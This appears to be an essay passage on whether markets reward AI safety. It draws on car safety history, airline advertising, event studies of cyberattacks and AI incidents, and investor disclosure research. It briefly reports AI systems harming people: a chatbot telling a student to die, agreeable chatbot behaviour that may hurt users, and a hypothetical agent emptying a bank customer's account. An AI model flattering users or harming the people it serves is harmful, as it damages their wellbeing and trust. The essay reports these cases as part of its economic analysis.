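Experiments can vary a product's safety while keeping everything else about it the same, which never happens in real markets. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people about a self-driving car that must either sacrifice its passenger or kill several pedestrians. In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But while participants wanted other people to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers, they preferred a car for themselves that would always protect its passengers.

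This dilemma is very rare on real roads, and the participants were not spending money. But the result fits how Waymo's passengers behaved after the school bus recall. People may sincerely approve of a product that protects strangers but still buy one that protects themselves.

König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) found a similar split in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, but Not for Green AI*. They asked more than 1,000 Germans to choose between imaginary AI assistants with different features and prices. Participants would pay more for an assistant that made its workings clearer, which helps the buyer, but not for one that did less damage to the environment, which mostly helps other people.

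Neither experiment varied the safety of a chatbot directly. A more useful experiment would offer people two equally capable chatbots, tell them how often each gives dangerous medical advice, and vary the price to measure how much extra they would pay for the safer one. A second version could describe harm to strangers instead, to measure how much less people would pay. Researchers could compare both amounts with the earlier invented example, in which a company that paid for a tenth of the harm it caused needed $48 from each customer who could judge its product.

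### Which buyers create pressure for safety

Large businesses are the most promising buyers of safer AI products because they can test a product before they sign a contract, and they suffer when it leaks data or invents facts. Their spending gives developers a good reason to work on reliability and security. But there is little evidence that these businesses pay for safeguards against harm to anyone else, and Claude's skill at coding explains their purchases so far more easily than its safety does.

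Individual users put much weaker pressure on developers. The Pentagon dispute suggests that some will switch apps quickly when a company takes a public stand. But most cannot judge a safety test, and many like the agreeable behaviour that may hurt them. Publishing test results would help users judge safety but do little to change that preference.

Robotaxi passengers have a direct interest in a safe ride and seem willing to pay more for one. They still depend on regulators to find out what a company is hiding, as the Cruise case showed, and people on the street need regulators to protect them.

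Customers who want a harmful feature, as many of Grok's customers did in January, push developers away from safeguards. A government can be such a customer, and it can also punish a supplier that refuses.

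## What older industries and share prices show

Customers have had only a few years to reward AI companies for safety or punish them for neglecting it. Carmakers and airlines have had decades to learn how customers respond to safety, and car companies now advertise their crash-test results while airlines avoid the subject. Share prices provide another kind of evidence, because they should fall when investors expect a safety failure to cost a company money.

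### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

In late 1955 Ford began to advertise its 1956 cars as safer than before. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to cushion the driver in a crash. Buyers could also order a padded dashboard and seat belts, which cost about $9 a seat, according to Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts Selling Safety Ahead of Its Time*. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, pushed the campaign through. The campaign faded after a few months, and many people in the industry concluded that safety does not sell.

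Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, disputes that conclusion. One in seven buyers ordered belts, far more than Ford had expected. McNamara said that 43 percent ordered the padding. Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline A New Flavor in an Old Wrapper* says that 20 percent of cars had belts and that the supplier could not keep up. If so, even more people may have wanted them.

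The sceptics were looking at total sales. Henry Ford II complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* holds that promoting safety did not sell more cars, and Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* finds that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet.

Both sides can be right, because someone who ordered belts was willing to pay for safety but might have bought a Ford anyway. Chevrolet also offered belts and a padded dashboard that year, so a buyer who wanted them did not have to change brands. The extra revenue was also small, about $2.60 per Ford sold if one buyer in seven ordered two belts.

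Buyers in 1956 also knew little about safety. Many believed it was better to be thrown clear of a crash, although researchers at Cornell University had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Nash, a smaller carmaker, had put belts in about 40,000 cars in 1949 and 1950 with hardly any publicity. A year later, only about 1,000 customers were using them. Belts had no consistent standard, and shoppers could not tell whether Ford's door latches held better than Chevrolet's. Ronan thinks Ford had the money to correct these misconceptions, and that its retreat delayed action on car safety for almost a decade, until about the time of the 1966 law.

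### What public crash tests changed

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use the design, and built its reputation on protecting the people in its cars. Its history suggests that some buyers will choose a brand for its safety, although Volvo remained small compared with Ford or General Motors.

It is hard for a buyer to tell whether a reputation for safety is deserved. In 1990 Volvo ran an American advertisement in which a monster truck drove over a row of cars and crushed all but the Volvo. The production crew had reinforced the Volvo and weakened some of the others. Volvo withdrew the advertisement after the Texas attorney general investigated, but an ordinary viewer could not have known the test was rigged.

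Public crash tests gave buyers better safety information by letting them compare how similar cars performed in the same crash. The US road safety agency began publishing results in 1979 and introduced star ratings for 1994 models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began rating cars in a tougher frontal test in 1995, and Euro NCAP began publishing European ratings in 1997.

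In one of Euro NCAP's first crash tests, the Rover 100, a small British car, earned a single star for protecting adults. Its sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. In the same year as the test, Volvo's S40 became the first car to earn four stars, which carmakers had said was impossible.

It is hard to tell how much the Rover's rating contributed to the collapse in its sales, because the car's basic design dated from 1980 and newer rivals were better in other ways. Cars with good ratings are often new models with better engines and more attractive styling. A fairer test would follow sales of unchanged cars after their ratings changed. The Insurance Institute made this possible in 2012, when several cars with excellent ratings did badly in its new frontal test.

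Airbags also became easier to sell, in large part because of the law. General Motors offered them on some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000. By 1990 Chrysler was advertising driver's airbags as standard equipment in all its American-made cars. A federal rule by then required some form of automatic protection, either airbags or belts that fastened themselves. Chrysler's choice suggests it expected buyers to value airbags, but it could no longer save money by offering neither.

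The ratings changed what carmakers built, whether or not they affected sales. Few cars did well in the Insurance Institute's frontal test at first, but within about ten years nearly all new ones earned its top rating, so that rating no longer distinguished one brand from another.

Progress was slower for people outside the car. From the start, Euro NCAP tested how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, but carmakers paid much less attention to that score than to those for occupants. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined the scores, so a car that protected pedestrians poorly could no longer earn five stars. Buyers who wanted a five-star car for their own protection then gave carmakers a reason to protect pedestrians as well. A similar rating for AI could combine reliability, which customers want, with safeguards for third parties. Testers would have to update the rating whenever the developer changed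 the product.

### Why airlines do not advertise safety

Airlines avoid advertising their safety. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, says this convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

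The difference from cars probably comes from what the customer is deciding. A family shopping for a car will drive anyway, so safety can be a reason to pick one brand over another, but a nervous traveller may be deciding whether to fly at all. An airline that advertises better maintenance might win a few passengers from a rival, but it also reminds everyone that maintenance can fail. The whole market depends on the public believing that flying is safe, so every airline suffers if people stop believing it.

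Passengers do not seem to punish an airline much for a fatal crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found little sign that US airlines lost passengers after such crashes before deregulation in 1978, and only weak signs after deregulation. Travellers may reasonably think that one crash is weak evidence about the airline's next flight, or they may trust the regulator to ground an unsafe fleet.

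Gioino argues that Anthropic is repeating Pan Am's mistake because Amodei's warnings reassure engineers, business customers and investors but make the general public afraid of all AI, including Claude. An Anthropic television advertisement showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes.

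The poll shows distrust, but not that Anthropic caused it. Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, and AI use has kept growing despite people's doubts. The airline comparison also leaves out regulation. Airlines can say nothing about safety because passengers know that regulators license pilots and inspect aircraft, so an airline does not have to prove its own safety. An AI company that stopped talking about safety would have no comparable system to rely on.

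AI companies face both situations. A bank choosing between two AI agents may prefer the safer one, much as a car buyer does. But if an agent empties a customer's account, the bank may use no agents for a while, and the careful developer loses the sale too.

### How an event study works

Investors try to anticipate such losses, and researchers measure their reaction with an event study, which compares how a share price moved around a piece of news with how it would probably have moved without it.

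Take an invented company worth $50 billion, whose shares usually rise or fall 1.5 percent when the whole market moves 1 percent. On the day it reports an accident, the market rises 1 percent and its shares fall 0.5 percent. Researchers would have expected a rise of 1.5 percent, so the abnormal return is

−0.5% − 1.5% = −2%

and shareholders have lost $1 billion compared with what they could have expected. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to understand it. They then average the result over many companies, because other news can move any single share price on the same day.

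Borenstein and Zimmerman found that an airline lost about 1 percent of its market value on average after a fatal crash, far less than the crash cost society. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that the share price fell only when the airline was to blame. Investors were apparently estimating what the crash would cost the company.

After a crash, a rival airline's share price can rise or fall. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found that rivals' shares did better if they flew many of the same routes as the airline that crashed. This suggests that some passengers switch airlines and others fly less.

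Such spillovers can distort an event study. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD rises. A researcher who compares Intel with that index will overestimate how much the news hurt Intel. The same problem would arise if an accident at one AI company sent customers to its competitors.

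### What cyberattacks cost shareholders

Cyberattacks are the closest well-studied comparison for AI incidents. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies from 2012 to 2022. Share prices fell by an average of 0.89 percent over three days, a total of $277 billion in lost market value. A few very large companies account for much of that total, so the average loss per incident was about $1.7 billion while the median was $123 million.

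The headline figure is much less certain than it looks. Many of the companies were in technology, and their shares tend to move together. If five of them fall on the same day for the same reason, they do not provide five independent pieces of evidence. With n companies and an average correlation of r between their unexplained price movements, the uncertainty grows by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1)r)

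Celeny and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.012 between companies, but with 48 companies even that would make the uncertainty 25 percent larger than if there were no correlation. Share prices also fluctuate more than usual around an attack, so an ordinary day's fluctuations are the wrong basis for comparison.

The table shows the effect of correcting for both problems in a sample of 126 incidents at 48 companies, where the average fall was 0.78 percent. Researchers usually call a fall statistically significant only if the test statistic is below about −1.96.

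| Correction | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| None | −2.43 |
| Shares moving together | −1.81 |
| Shares moving together and swinging more around an attack | −1.03 |

Cyberattacks may still cost shareholders money. The best estimate is a fall of nearly 1 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

The results for data breaches are more consistent with a real loss. The breaches lowered share prices by about 1.3 percent, or $1.9 billion on average. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of the study by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, concludes that investors react selectively. I would not put too much weight on the exact number, since testing ten kinds of incident gives a fair chance that one will look significant by luck. But researchers had already found in 2003 that share prices fell after breaches of confidential data and not after other breaches, which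 makes luck less likely. The larger estimate for health care companies, a fall of 5.2 percent, is based on about ten incidents.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, report larger and clearer losses. In their sample of 776 attacks on American companies, the average company lost $309 million in value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. The fall was greater for severe attacks, for companies attacked for the first time, and when influential media covered the story, though newspapers also give more coverage to attacks that do more damage. A sample this large can detect a smaller average effect, but it still requires a correction for shares that move together.

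Investors can estimate how much a theft of customer records will cost a company. American states require companies to notify the people affected, who may sue or leave, and listed companies must report material cyberattacks. Few AI incidents are as clearly documented as these thefts.

### What companies tell investors about AI incidents

Evidence on share prices after AI incidents is still limited. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average loss of 21 percent, but they studied only five companies. Four falls of 5 percent and one of 85 percent would produce the same average, so we can learn almost nothing from their result about what a typical AI incident costs.

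There is more evidence on what companies tell investors. Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks, meaning risks a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the disclosures the companies involved filed before and after each one. They checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk, not whether it had described the incident itself.

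Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for about half the incidents. When Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, for example, the company had already warned investors about that type of risk. But it had not disclosed the type of harm that occurred when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

| Kind of harm | Never disclosed, all years | Earlier incidents | Recent incidents |
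|---|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean groups | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social harms, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies now disclose far more AI risks than they did before ChatGPT, but they still disclose almost no risks of harm to society as a whole. Only 1 percent of social harms matched a risk the company had disclosed in advance, compared with 29 percent when Allmendinger and colleagues randomly reassigned the types of risk among each company's incidents. The gap is therefore not just a result of companies disclosing few risks overall.

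Fraud often involves a deepfake advertisement that a criminal places on somebody else's platform. The victims lose money, but Section 230 largely shields the platform from liability. Companies never disclosed the risk in 42 percent of fraud incidents. Legal immunity can thus keep a harm out of the information investors receive.

The figures probably make the companies look better than they are. A general sentence about inaccurate AI output can count as a match, and nearly half of the valid matches depended on sentences about the company's AI as a whole. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

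Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether listed companies reported their AI incidents in their filings. Of 307 incidents at 21 companies, only four appeared specifically in filings over the next year. Filings mentioned a related legal consequence for another three. The disclosed cases tended to involve large financial losses or legal proceedings, such as Zillow's loss of about $304 million and General Motors' loss of about $478 million on Cruise. Companies left out 40 of the 42 most severe incidents. Severity alone made no detectable difference to disclosure, although seven cases are too few to rule one out.

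None of this means that the companies broke the law, because an incident can be terrible for one person and still be immaterial to a company worth a trillion dollars. But disclosure to investors can improve safety when the law specifically requires it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports.

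### Whether investors demand a higher return for AI risk

A share price may hardly move after an incident because investors had already allowed for the risk. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and others that found share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Researchers can look for signs that investors have allowed for a risk by checking whether shares more exposed to it earn higher returns over time, which would compensate investors for bearing it.

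Yanhui Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to track news about four types of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Each month Shen ranked companies by how strongly their share prices had moved with unexpected news of each type, then compared the returns of the most sensitive fifth with those of the least sensitive fifth.

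Only misinformation produced a consistent difference. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, the most sensitive shares earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points more per month, or about 6 to 7 points more per year. The other three types showed no reliable effect. System failures did not produce enough distinct news coverage to test, so the study provides no evidence on whether investors care about them.

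The articles behind Shen's "misinformation" measure were mostly about elections, politics and regulation, so the name is misleading. Coverage peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders on AI, and Shen suggests that investors were responding to uncertainty about AI policy. This fits the findings of a different researcher, Kris Shen (2025), who showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* that such uncertainty raises the return investors expect.

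The evidence is fairly fragile. Without the adjustments, the difference in returns was not statistically significant. The gap in sensitivity between the two groups of shares also shrank by about 95 percent in the month after Shen ranked them, so it is unclear how much extra risk investors were being paid to take.

When investors demand a higher return, companies pay more to raise money. If the policy explanation is right, a delay that leaves the eventual rules uncertain could therefore impose some of the cost it was meant to avoid.

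### Harm that never reaches the share price

Share prices cannot measure harm that nobody can make the company pay for. Imagine two companies, each worth $100 billion, whose AI products each do $2 billion of damage. One leaks its customers' medical records, and its shares fall 1.5 percent because investors expect settlements and lost business to cost it $1.5 billion. The other company's product floods a country with false news stories. Nobody can prove which stories changed which votes, so investors expect the company to pay nothing, and its shares do not move.

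An event study would put the cost of the leak at $1.5 billion and the cost of the false stories at zero. It would measure the share of the harm that each company pays for, which also determines whether safety work makes money in the earlier profit formula. Investors might even welcome news that the second company had cancelled a $50 million safeguard, since its profits would rise.

If a new law created an even chance that regulators would fine the second company $2 billion, investors should take $1 billion off its value, even though its product would be no more dangerous than before.
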